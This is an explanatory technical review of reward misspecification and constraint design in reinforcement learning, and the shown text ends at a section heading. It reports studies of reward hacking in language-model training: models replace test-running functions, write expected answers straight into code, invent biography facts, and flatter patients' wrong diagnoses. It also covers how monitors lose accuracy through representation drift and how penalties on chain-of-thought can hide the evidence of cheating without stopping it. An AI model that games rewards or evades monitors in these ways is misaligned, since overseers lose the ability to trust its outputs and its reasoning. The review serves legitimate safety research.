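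Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each step on which the vase's state differs from the baseline. An agent that leaves the vase off the belt for the last 17 steps gets 33 points, while one that puts it back after one step gets 49. The agent loses no points for moving in this environment, so even a tiny penalty can make offsetting worthwhile.

The researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is offsetting, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Agents with the do-nothing baseline scored 0 under several distance measures, including discounted versions of two measures: how hard it is to return to the baseline, and relative reachability, which compares how many states the agent can still reach. Some measures that ignored reversible changes avoided the problem because they didn't penalize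 taking the vase off the belt, so the agent had nothing to offset.

The error here was in the choice of baseline, since the sensors worked and the program computed the distance correctly. Krakovna and colleagues replaced the baseline with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action then incurs its penalty once, and putting the vase back doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. With this baseline, the agent avoided offsetting under all the penalties they tested. Because putting a vase on a belt does its damage later, the comparison also has to simulate what would happen if the agent took no further action.

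The new baseline also has a weakness. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent then incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Rewards that do not encode the formula

Even with correct labels and the right formula, the rewards can favour a policy that breaks the rule. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hahn, Perez and colleagues found this flaw in a 2014 scheme by Sadigh and colleagues, which was the first to derive rewards from an automaton when the agent does not know the environment's probabilities.

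The scheme applies to rules about behaviour that never ends, such as "eventually stay at the goal forever". It uses a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs, each made up of a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. A run satisfies the rule if, for at least one pair, it makes bad transitions only finitely often and good transitions infinitely often. The scheme picks one pair, rewards its good transitions and penalises its bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the rule with certainty, then for at least one pair, every optimal policy does too, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

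The counterexample has four cells arranged in a square. The agent starts in one corner, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The other two cells are good. The rule is to avoid the forbidden cell and eventually stay in one of the good cells forever. The agent can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to one of the two adjacent cells; suppose each is equally likely.

An agent that goes once and then rests always satisfies the rule. However, the two good cells belong to different pairs, and the reward for each pair favours only one of them. If the agent lands in the other, resting there is worth no more than breaking the rule, so the reward-maximising policy goes again. It then has a 50% chance of entering the forbidden cell and a 50% chance of returning to the start. Let x be the probability that this policy eventually reaches the rewarded cell:

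x = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2)x, so x = 2/3.

The policy therefore enters the forbidden cell a third of the time, although the agent could have avoided it entirely. Choosing the other pair gives the same result, and a larger penalty doesn't help.

Hahn and colleagues also found a problem that occurs with a single pair. A policy that is certain to make a good transition every ten steps satisfies the rule. A policy with a 50% chance of making one at every step and a 50% chance of never making any satisfies it only half the time. But with 1 point per good transition, the unreliable policy earns a higher long-run average reward, 0.5 compared with 0.1.

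*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with a robot that patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D, and earns a reward for each completed round. An electrical wire hangs in the passage between A and B. The robot can avoid it by going from A to B through D and C and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of being permanently disabled. The safe round uses six passages, and the round past the repaired wire uses four. If the passages are equally long and each round earns 1 point, the long-run average reward per passage is 1/6, or about 0.17, for the safe policy and 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 for the risky one.

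An override can correct this. If a damaged robot receives ζ for each period in which it could have crossed a passage, the risky policy averages 0.2 + 0.2ζ, and the safe policy is better if ζ is below −1/6. But if the chance of damage is q, ζ must be below 1/4 − 1/(12q), which is about −83 for a risk of 1 in 1,000. As q approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit.

### Why no single discounted reward always works

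*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that this difficulty is not limited to particular schemes. It considers two simple kinds of objective, reachability ("eventually reach the goal") and safety ("never enter a bad state"). For some sets of states and actions, no reward machine with discounting has the right optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities. The result also covers rewards that depend on the agent's whole history in more complicated ways.

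The proof for reachability gives the agent a choice between two actions:

1. Suppose action 1 always reaches the goal and action 2 never does. A correct reward must give action 1 a higher return, by some margin.
2. Because of discounting, everything that happens after some step t can change the return by only a small fraction of that margin.
3. Now alter the probabilities slightly. Action 1 fails on rare occasions, while action 2 leads to a very long wait and then certainly reaches the goal.
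4. Action 2 is now better for reaching the goal, but the two returns have hardly changed, so action 1 still has the higher return.

A similar argument applies to safety rules. Suppose there are no task rewards and γ = 0.9. One action carries an immediate 1% risk of a violation and is safe from then on. The other leads to a state with a 0.1% risk at every step, which makes an eventual violation certain. If the total penalty for a violation is P points, the expected discounted penalty is 0.01P for the first action and about 0.0089P for the second. The reward-maximising agent therefore chooses the second action, however large P is. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the second action's expected penalty to about 0.09P, so the agent chooses the first. But if the risk per step were 0.01%, the agent would again choose the second action, even with γ = 0.99.

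This does not contradict the finite penalties that Thomas, Massiani and *ROSARL* derive, which depend on known limits on delay or risk in the environment. Alur and colleagues fix the reward first and then choose probabilities that make it fail. In the patrol example, for each risk above zero, some finite penalty works, but designers who know nothing about the risk cannot tell which one.

A long-run average of rewards does better. Alur and colleagues show that it can represent both reachability and safety exactly. For safety, the agent receives 1 point at every step until it breaks the rule and 0 from then on, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of never breaking the rule. This is a permanent override with ζ = 0 and a constant task reward of 1. It works because the agent has no other task whose rewards could outweigh the rule.

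Hahn and colleagues' 2018 paper also gives a correct replacement for the scheme it criticises. Each good transition has a small chance of ending the run in a special state, and the agent maximises its probability of getting there. It is certain to get there if good transitions recur forever, but a few early ones add little to the probability. If the agent can satisfy the rule with certainty, a chance of any size works in theory. Otherwise, the chance must be below a limit that depends on the environment's unknown probabilities. In a test with 41 states, one strategy passed through many good transitions before ending in failure. When the chance was too large, the learning algorithm gave this strategy the same value as the correct one and chose between them at random.

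*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) removed the dependence on unknown probabilities. It translates any rule of this kind into a reward machine whose best long-run average policies also have the highest probability of satisfying the rule. The machine needs memory and must observe the environment's transitions as well as their labels. The paper also proves that an agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit by approximately solving a series of discounted problems. But no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a fixed amount of training, because a rare event may not have occurred yet.

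### Interfering with the sensor

An agent may also be able to change what the monitor observes. Suppose the delivery robot makes many deliveries in one episode and can push a box over the floor sensor. Pushing the box reduces the reward by 6 points once, and each later delivery through the cell gives 4 points more than the permitted route. Covering the sensor then increases the total reward if the robot makes at least two such deliveries.

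Researchers call this reward tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, but say the boundary is imprecise because a reward function could in principle prohibit tampering if the state records its effects. A monitor would need an added fact such as *sensor covered*, and detecting that requires a second sensor that the robot cannot cover as easily.

### The cleaning gridworld

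In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small environment where hiding dirt from a sensor is easier than removing it. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells and a disposal bin in another. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. Each episode lasts 40 steps.

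The proxy reward is the number of cells that the sensor reads as clean, including those covered by a rug. It starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt delivered to the bin. On 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered dirt averaged a final proxy reward of 24.0 and delivered no dirt. One that took dirt to the bin averaged a final proxy reward of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries.

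Osei then trained two agents with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the return from each action. Both were rewarded for increases in the proxy, with potential-based shaping to guide them towards the dirt and the bin. One agent also lost 2 points for each unit of "cost", an additive penalty and not an override. The cost was 1 whenever the agent covered dirt, and 1 at the end of the episode if it was still carrying some. Osei reports these results for the final policies:

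| | Proxy reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered (true reward) | 0 | 2 |
| Times dirt was covered | 2 | 0 |
| Total increase in proxy reward | 2 | 3 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The paper's main theoretical result is an identity for each episode:

total increase in proxy reward = total true reward + total cost.

Each unit of dirt that the agent covers, or picks up and never delivers, adds 1 to both the proxy and the cost. Each unit it delivers adds 1 to both the proxy and the true reward. Dirt left on the floor adds nothing. In this environment, the cost therefore equals the proxy minus the true reward.

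The reported results support the identity less clearly than Osei suggests. For the penalised agent, 3 = 2 + 1. This agent covered nothing, so its cost of 1 must come from a unit it was still carrying at the end, although the paper describes the policy as free of abandonment. For the other agent, the paper reports 2 = 0 + 2, but a rise in proxy reward from 20 to 23 is an increase of 3. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or the agent also picked up a unit whose cost is missing.

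Two features of the training may have made the undelivered unit more likely. The network's input includes the grid, the agent's position and whether it is carrying dirt, but not the number of steps left, so the agent cannot tell when the final penalty will come. Discounting also weakens that penalty. With γ = 0.95, a loss of 2 points 20 steps later counts as about 0.72 points, less than the 1 point the agent gains by picking up the dirt. Delivering the dirt still gives a higher discounted return, but picking it up and never delivering it gives more than leaving it alone.

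It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. Half of each training batch for the penalised agent came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. The paper describes the demonstrations only for that agent, but its settings table lists them under settings used for both agents "except where noted", so it is unclear whether the baseline had them too. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations and the penalised agent's true reward fell back towards the baseline, so the penalty alone was apparently not enough to keep the agent cleaning honestly. The penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes and the baseline for 500, and both used a single layout.

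Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward during training. But by the identity, subtracting 1 point per unit of cost from the proxy would give exactly the true total, before discounting. A designer who can compute the cost already has the information the dirt sensor lacks, and could use it to correct the sensor's count. Osei's proposed guarantee from a hard cap on cost relies on the same information.

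Osei wrote the cost to penalize two known exploits, covering dirt and failing to deliver it. If the robot could also push a unit of dirt under furniture, where the sensor couldn't detect it, the proxy would rise by 1 while the true reward and the cost stayed at 0, so the identity would fail. Before shaping and discounting, the robot would earn −1 for covering a unit of dirt and +1 for either delivering it or pushing it under furniture, but pushing it under furniture wouldn't require a trip to the bin.

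## Learned monitors that penalise language models in training

Osei could write the cleaning robot's penalty by hand because the exploits were known in advance. Developers of language models rarely have a full list of exploits, so they train or prompt a second system to recognise cheating in general. This monitor scores each answer during training, and a suspicious score either lowers the answer's reward or removes the answer from the update. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that learned monitors can reduce cheating, but a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work once a model trains against it.

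### Probes, judges and three tasks with loopholes

Researchers use two main kinds of learned monitor, probes and judges. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe itself stays fixed, but it is only partly external to the agent because training changes the activations it reads. A judge is a second language model that reads the answer and rates how suspicious it looks.

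Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested both kinds on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They built three tasks, each with a loophole:

- **Coding.** The model solves programming problems with automatic tests. Valid code earns 0.5 points, and passing every test earns another 3. An answer can also replace the function that runs the tests, and so collect all 3.5 points without solving the problem.
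- **Medical chat.** The model answers patients' questions, each of which suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. Matching a physician's answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient still earns 0.5.
- **Biography.** The model writes a paragraph about a famous person. It earns points for the number of factual claims, the share of them that a Wikipedia article supports, and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counts double, so a model that knows few facts can gain by inventing some.

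The researchers ran each setting ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They switched off the model's written reasoning, so the judge saw only the question and the answer. In the coding task, they counted a run as cheating if cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones or if correct answers fell to less than half their original rate. Without a monitor, all ten coding runs counted as cheating.

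They trained the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), sampling 16 answers to each question and comparing their rewards. GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Each answer is a whole episode with a single reward, so a one-step override and a permanent one are the same here.

### What happens to a flagged answer

Wong and colleagues subtract the monitor's penalty from the reward. The standard penalty is a fixed amount, equal to the reward for a correct solution, and applies to every flagged answer. The "progressive" penalty is proportional to the monitor's score, so most answers lose some reward. Their third method, screening, drops flagged answers from the reward comparison, so training neither encourages nor discourages them.

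The table shows these rules in the coding task, and an override that none of these experiments used. It sets ζ to 0.5 so that a flagged cheat receives the same reward as under the additive penalty.

| Answer | Task reward | If flagged: additive penalty of 3 | If flagged: override with ζ = 0.5 | If flagged: screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cheat | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Dropped |
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Dropped |
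| Honest failure (valid code) | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | Dropped |

The additive penalty reduces a cheating answer's reward to that of an honest failure. But if the monitor mistakenly flags an honest failure, that answer also loses 3 points, even though it gained nothing from the tests. The override leaves the honest failure's reward unchanged.

If the monitor flags all 16 answers to a question, an override gives them all the same reward, ζ, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. A fixed additive penalty lowers all 16 rewards by the same amount, so correct answers still score above incorrect ones.

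Very large penalties also weaken the training signal from the task, because Wong and colleagues' version of GRPO divides each reward difference by the group's standard deviation, which a large penalty increases. Suppose a group has two correct answers at 3.5, twelve honest failures at 0.5 and two answers flagged as cheating. If the flagged answers receive 0.5, the correct answers are about 3 standard deviations above the failures. If the flagged answers receive −20, that gap shrinks to about 0.4. The model then learns mostly to avoid being flagged and much less about how to solve the problem.

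Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, also subtract their monitors' scores from the reward. Their formatting check partly overrides the reward, like the veto for image models. If an answer lacks a properly marked passage of reasoning followed by readable code, the check lowers any positive task reward to 0 and then subtracts 0.5.

### Accuracy before training

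Wong and colleagues trained their first coding probe on unrelated examples of deceptive and flattering text. On a test set of coding answers, it was 76% accurate, catching 51% of cheats and wrongly flagging about 10% of other answers. Their first judge, Qwen3 235B, was 86% accurate, catching 67% of cheats and wrongly flagging 3.5% of other answers.

With a 3-point penalty from either monitor, models still cheated in most runs. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did much worse than models trained without the loophole.

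To find out how much of this was due to inaccuracy, the researchers built artificial monitors that gave the true label of each answer, except for random errors. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe and judge at preventing cheating and preserving what the model learned about coding. The 70% monitor was less accurate than either real monitor.

Random errors do less harm because they make a monitor miss every kind of cheating equally often. A real monitor's errors have patterns, and training favours the answers it misses, just as it favoured the edge that the delivery robot's floor sensor didn't cover. Among the artificial monitors, higher accuracy led to less cheating and better coding, but the real monitors did worse than their accuracy would predict.

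A comparison of judges supports the same conclusion. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same accuracy before training, 85.2% and 85.7%, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although Wong and colleagues tested only four. Reasoning before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

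Switching to a different judge after training is not a reliable check either. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, Qwen's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

A probe trained on the exploit itself did much better. Wong and colleagues collected answers from three runs in which the model had learned to cheat, and trained a probe that was 93.5% accurate on similar answers. It suppressed cheating both when they repeated those three runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the probe scored the trained model's activations an average of 0.32 lower than the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this representation drift. They found no drift in the repeated runs, but few developers could afford to train a model once to collect its exploits and then repeat the same training.

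Drift can make a successful run misleading. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never started cheating, so every flag was a false alarm. The flags gradually disappeared during training, which looked like an improvement. But in tests on known cheats, the share the probe caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had started cheating later, the probe would probably have missed about half of the cheats.

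### When cheating has the higher expected reward

Even without drift, an imperfect monitor may leave cheating more profitable than honest work. Wong and colleagues calculate the expected rewards for the artificial monitor with 90% accuracy:

1. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points and loses 3 of them 90% of the time. Its expected reward is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.
2. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time at the stage when cheating usually takes off. Before any penalty, it is worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55.
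3. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the expected reward falls to 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

The paper describes the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, which would give about 1.45. Its figure of 1.25 is correct only if they fall on all honest attempts, including failures, but honest work is better in either case.

By the same calculation, if the monitor's accuracy is a, cheating is worth 3.5 − 3a and an honest attempt is worth 1.55 − 3(1 − a). The two break even at a = 0.825.

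| Accuracy of the monitor | Expected reward from cheating | Expected reward from an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 82.5% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |

A monitor with 50% accuracy is no better than chance. It lowers both rewards by 1.5 points on average, so the advantage of cheating stays at 1.95, the same as without a monitor.

Real monitors miss cheats and raise false alarms at different rates, so a single accuracy figure can hide the incentive to cheat. At the rates measured before training, cheating under the Qwen3 235B judge was worth about 1.48 points and an honest attempt about 1.45. Cheating was already slightly better, so the judge did not have to lose much accuracy to fail. The initial incentive to cheat was larger under the artificial monitor with 70% accuracy, where cheating was ahead by 0.75 points. That monitor still did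 at least as well in training, which suggests that the pattern of errors mattered more than the initial incentive.

An override would tolerate more random errors than the additive penalty. With ζ = 0.5, the break-even accuracy falls from 82.5% to about 74%, because honest failures no longer lose points when the monitor flags them by mistake.

The break-even accuracy, at which the monitor removes the incentive to cheat, also depends on how hard the problems are. If the model solves a share p of them and the additive penalty equals the 3-point reward for a correct solution, the break-even accuracy is 1 − p/2. Training began with a 20% solve rate, so the break-even accuracy was 90%. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the solve rate for that problem is the one that matters, and it can be far below the average. If the model never solves a problem, a 3-point penalty removes the incentive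 to cheat only if the monitor is perfect. With a 90% accurate monitor, the penalty would have to be above 3.75 points.

Wong and colleagues raised the model's initial solve rate from 20% to 49% by choosing easier training problems. Without a monitor, the share of runs that cheated fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Continuing the easier runs for twice as long made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating. Even at a 49% solve rate, cheating has the higher expected reward without a monitor, so the easier problems may have helped by giving honest solutions more chances to earn a reward before the model discovered the exploit.

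### Monitor reward dominance

A larger penalty makes cheating less profitable, but it also makes the monitor's score a larger part of what the model learns from. Wong and colleagues call the size of this part monitor reward dominance. They measure it over the first 20 training steps, before cheating has appeared:

dominance = average of |monitor penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|).

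Suppose 20% of answers are correct and almost all contain valid code, so the average task reward is about 1.1. If the monitor subtracts 3 points from one answer in ten, the average penalty is 0.3 and the dominance is about 0.3/1.1 = 0.27. Doubling either the penalty or the number of flagged answers doubles the dominance.

The researchers varied the size of the penalty from half to twice the correctness reward, adjusted the monitors' sensitivity, and compared fixed penalties with progressive ones. Higher dominance was associated with less cheating (correlation −0.65). Small penalties, and monitors that flagged few answers, did not reduce cheating, and the model kept using the exploit despite occasional penalties.

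With probes, higher dominance also correlated with larger falls in the probe's scores, but more weakly (−0.24). The judges' dominance never rose above 0.15, so the measure could not distinguish between judge settings.

At the strongest setting, a progressive penalty of up to 6 points, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning that the model stopped producing correct solutions. At the start of training, the average answer lost almost 3 points, about as much as a correct solution could earn. In the example Wong and colleagues present, correctness and penalties both fell to zero, leaving only the 0.5 points for valid code. Such a run looks ideal if judged by the monitor's readings alone. Only 12 of the paper's 670 training runs degenerated, two of them from a different cause.

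A strong penalty does not always lead to this outcome. Zhou and Tao note that in an earlier study of probes by Taufeeque and colleagues, models became honest when the probe's penalty and the penalty for moving too far from the original model were both strong enough. Wong and colleagues also used the latter penalty but did not vary its strength.

### Dropping answers instead of penalising them

Screening removes the direct pressure to lower the monitor's score. Screening with a probe completely prevented representation drift, but in some runs the model still learned to cheat from answers that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

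More surprisingly, cheating took over in four of ten runs even when the researchers screened with the true labels, which caught every answer they defined as cheating. They counted an answer as cheating only if it successfully replaced the tests and did not solve the problem. An answer that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution kept its full reward, and so trained the model to replace the tests. Screening also only dropped the cheating answers, whereas a penalty would have pushed the model away from them and perhaps from similar answers too.

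In December 2025, the same researchers had reached a different view, that penalties were better than screening at preventing cheating. They based this on a smaller set of experiments with an earlier version of the coding task. Across all their monitors, four screening runs ended with a cheating rate above 20%, compared with one penalty run. At the same monitor accuracy, screening reduced coding performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did. A probe used as a penalty prevented cheating in all three runs, although it was only about 80% accurate during training.

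That probe was trained on examples of the exploit itself, like the successful probe in the later experiments. The 2026 paper bases its recommendation to screen with probes mainly on results from probes trained on unrelated data, whose scores drifted under a penalty. The earlier experiments also had three runs per setting instead of ten, and each run was half as long. In those shorter runs, screening with true labels produced an average cheating rate of only 0.9%, but the rate was rising slowly. The longer runs may have given this rise time to become the takeover seen in four of ten runs.

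Together, the two sets of results favour a penalty when the monitor covers the exploit, and screening when the monitor is a probe that does not. Screening also needs a sensitive monitor, because it has to remove near misses as well as cheats.

### Improved designs

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced the hardest training examples with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or combined the probe with screening. The changes in the table are relative to training with no monitor:

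| Task | Monitor | Effect of the original design on cheating | Change in cheating with the improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | None | −22.4% |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2% |
| Biography | Probe | None | −9% |
| Biography | Judge | None | −86.2% |

Both improved monitors reduced cheating in the medical task to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered medical performance by 1.2%, and the judge did not affect it.

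Accuracy was also a poor guide to how well the medical probe worked in training. Lowering the probe's threshold raised the share of cheats it caught from 18% to 75% and the share of other answers it wrongly flagged from 10% to 48%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 62% to 61%. The more sensitive version worked partly because dropping many honest answers harmed training less than rewarding many cheats. The easier questions and the switch to screening also helped.

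In the biography task, the probe caught 68% of fabrications on its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. The researchers counted a biography as cheating if it made more than about ten claims and the Wikipedia article supported fewer than 20% of them. The improved judge ended cheating by this definition, but the biographies were still unreliable. Wikipedia supported 32% of the claims from models trained with this judge, compared with 11% for models trained without a monitor and 49% for models trained without the loophole. An unsupported claim may still be true, because the checker saw only the opening part of each article.

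The biography task's main performance score would not have shown which model invented facts. It adds detail, accuracy and quality with equal weight and subtracts points for overly simple text. The model that invented facts scored 1.46, higher than the 1.25 scored by the model trained with the improved judge.

All these results come from one small model and three tasks with known loopholes. Wong and colleagues expect cheating in commercial training to be more varied and harder to label. They recommend using monitors alongside careful task design rather than instead of it.

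### Penalising written reasoning

A reasoning model's written reasoning, called the chain of thought, often reveals an intention to cheat, so a monitor can check it for signs of cheating. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues found that a training penalty based on the chain of thought can remove the visible evidence of cheating faster than it removes the cheating.

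Google's policy is to leave its monitors out of the reward so that written reasoning stays useful for monitoring. In its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says that "we avoid training directly against our monitors" and that it does not use their outputs as a training signal, which also rules out screening. Google does use the monitors to find weaknesses in its training environments, which it can then repair. Repairing an environment removes the reward for an exploit without giving the model any reason to change how it appears to the monitor.

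Keeping monitors out of training may not be enough to keep written reasoning informative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models with faulty rewards and no penalty from any monitor. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In another, the models compared two responses that people had rated as equally good, and the reward favoured choosing the one from Google's Gemini. The third task, in coding, rewarded solutions for passing some of the tests but not all.

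The models learned to follow the reward instead of the instructions in at least 93% of answers in the first two tasks and at least 59% in the coding task. Models trained with correct rewards did so in 5% of answers on average. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating answers. A penalty based on this monitor would therefore miss most violations from the start, before it had affected the model's reasoning.

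Yan and Hewitt improved detection by changing the training prompt instead of the reward. They had a language model study answers from training and infer what the reward actually favoured, then added this description to the prompt for a new training run. Models trained with this prompt mentioned the faulty reward more openly in their reasoning. Scores for how well a monitor could identify the problem rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. This makes cheating easier to detect but does not discourage it, because the reward still favours the same answers.

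### Low readings with and without cheating

Designers who use a monitor in training often watch its scores to see whether the penalty is working. Zhou and Tao tested whether low scores are good evidence that it is. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on short programming problems. The model could see one test for each problem, and the reward depended on passing it. The researchers kept other tests hidden to identify answers that passed only the visible one. The most common exploit was to write the visible test's expected answer directly into the code.

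The researchers first tested how well four monitors could distinguish cheating from honest answers in a fixed set. They measured how often each monitor scored a random cheating answer above a random honest one, where 50% is chance. A probe reached 77.5%, and two monitors based on the model's reasoning reached 75.1% and 73.2%. A judge that read the reasoning and code reached 50.5%, so the researchers did not train against it.

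The two reasoning-based monitors, SCL and Cut, estimate how early the model settles on its final answer. They cut off its reasoning partway, sample several answers, and count how many match the final one. SCL does this at five points in the reasoning, and Cut does it once, a quarter of the way through. Early commitment is a sign of this exploit, because the model can copy the expected answer before doing any work, but committing early is not itself cheating.

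These two penalties apply only to answers that score above the average for their group of eight. If all eight answers have the same score, none is penalised, however suspicious that score is. The penalties therefore have limited effect on behaviour that has spread to every answer.

Zhou and Tao trained the model three times with each monitor and then examined 128 answers from each run:

| Monitor used in training | Cheating rate in each of three runs, lowest to highest | Typical score on the trained measure |
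|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 98.4% | Not applicable |
| Probe | 95.3%, 96.1%, 96.9% | Near zero |
| SCL | 15.6%, 88.3%, 93.8% | Zero |
| Cut | 9.4%, 13.3%, 93.0% | Zero |

The median score was zero in all six runs with SCL or Cut, although the cheating rate ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random starting conditions. The average score was no better a guide to how much a run cheated. With Cut, the run that cheated most averaged 0.020, while the other two averaged 0.127 and 0.154.

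The probe scored near zero simply because it read the activations at a different position in training than in validation. The researchers had validated it at the end of the model's code, but during training it read the activations after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully. Its score there was close to zero from the first recorded step, so the model trained almost as if it had no monitor. The probe's good result on the fixed set of answers could not reveal this mistake.

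Three runs per monitor are too few to show that Cut works better than SCL, or that either reliably reduces cheating. Some cheating remained even in the runs with low rates, and it might have become dominant if training had continued past 120 steps. The penalty for moving away from the original model was also weak, a setting in which earlier work had found cheating common. The hidden tests, which played no part in the reward, distinguished the runs in every case.

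## Other ways to impose the constraint: separate costs and blocked actions

Overrides and additive penalties both act through the agent's reward. Designers have to choose a value that makes obeying earn more reward than violating, and the agent still gains from any violation the monitor misses. Two other methods leave the task reward unchanged. One counts violations as a separate cost and limits it, and the other blocks forbidden actions.

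### A separate budget for violations

A constrained Markov decision process is an MDP with a second number at each step, the cost, alongside the reward. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the model to a 1999 book by Altman. According to its publisher, Routledge, the book studies a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while maximising throughput. Every policy π has an expected return, J_r(π), and an expected total cost, J_c(π), which discounting shrinks in the same way. The designers choose a limit, d, and the problem becomes:

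maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Suppose the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 when the monitor detects it in the forbidden cell, and the designers set d = 0.1, so the robot may enter the cell on one delivery in ten on average. The short route has a return of 8 and a cost of 1, and the permitted route has a return of 4 and a cost of 0. A robot that takes the short route with probability p has an expected return of 4 + 4p and an expected cost of p. The best policy within the limit has p = 0.1 and an expected return of 4.4.

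For a small environment with known probabilities, linear programming can find this policy directly, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. In larger ones, researchers usually turn to the Lagrangian method, which combines the two totals into one:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ (lambda) is a price per unit of cost. For any fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out. The method is therefore an additive penalty whose size changes during training. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes the two steps that alternate:

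1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy for the reward r − λc.
2. Measure the policy's cost and adjust the multiplier.

*SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives the usual adjustment, in which η (eta) is a step size:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. It can't go below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for violations.

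### The multiplier on the delivery robot

Let η be 1 and let λ start at 0. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that in each round of training the robot finds the best route for the current λ and takes the permitted route if the two are tied. The short route is worth 8 − λ and the permitted route is worth 4.

| Round | λ | Value of the short route | Route taken | Cost minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
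| 1 | 0 | 8 | Short | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | Short | +0.9 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Permitted | −0.1 | 4.4 |
| 11 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Permitted | −0.1 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 4.1 | Short | +0.9 | 4.8 |
| 13 | 4.8 | 3.2 | Permitted | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| 22 | 3.9 | 4.1 | Short | +0.9 | 4.8 |

From round 12 on, the robot takes the short route every tenth round, the most the limit allows. The multiplier hovers around 4, which is the difference between the two returns, although nobody calculated it. If someone leaves a second parcel worth 20 points behind the forbidden cell, the multiplier climbs for 27 rounds to 24.3 and then hovers around 24.

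The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the robot broke the limit in six of the first twelve rounds, while the multiplier was still settling. Second, no single round produces the policy the designers asked for, because the robot either always takes the short route or never does. Only the average over many rounds comes to 10%. Massiani and colleagues' example with a fixed penalty had the same all-or-nothing behavior.

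In theory, the Lagrangian problem has the same best value as the original problem if some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition.

### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

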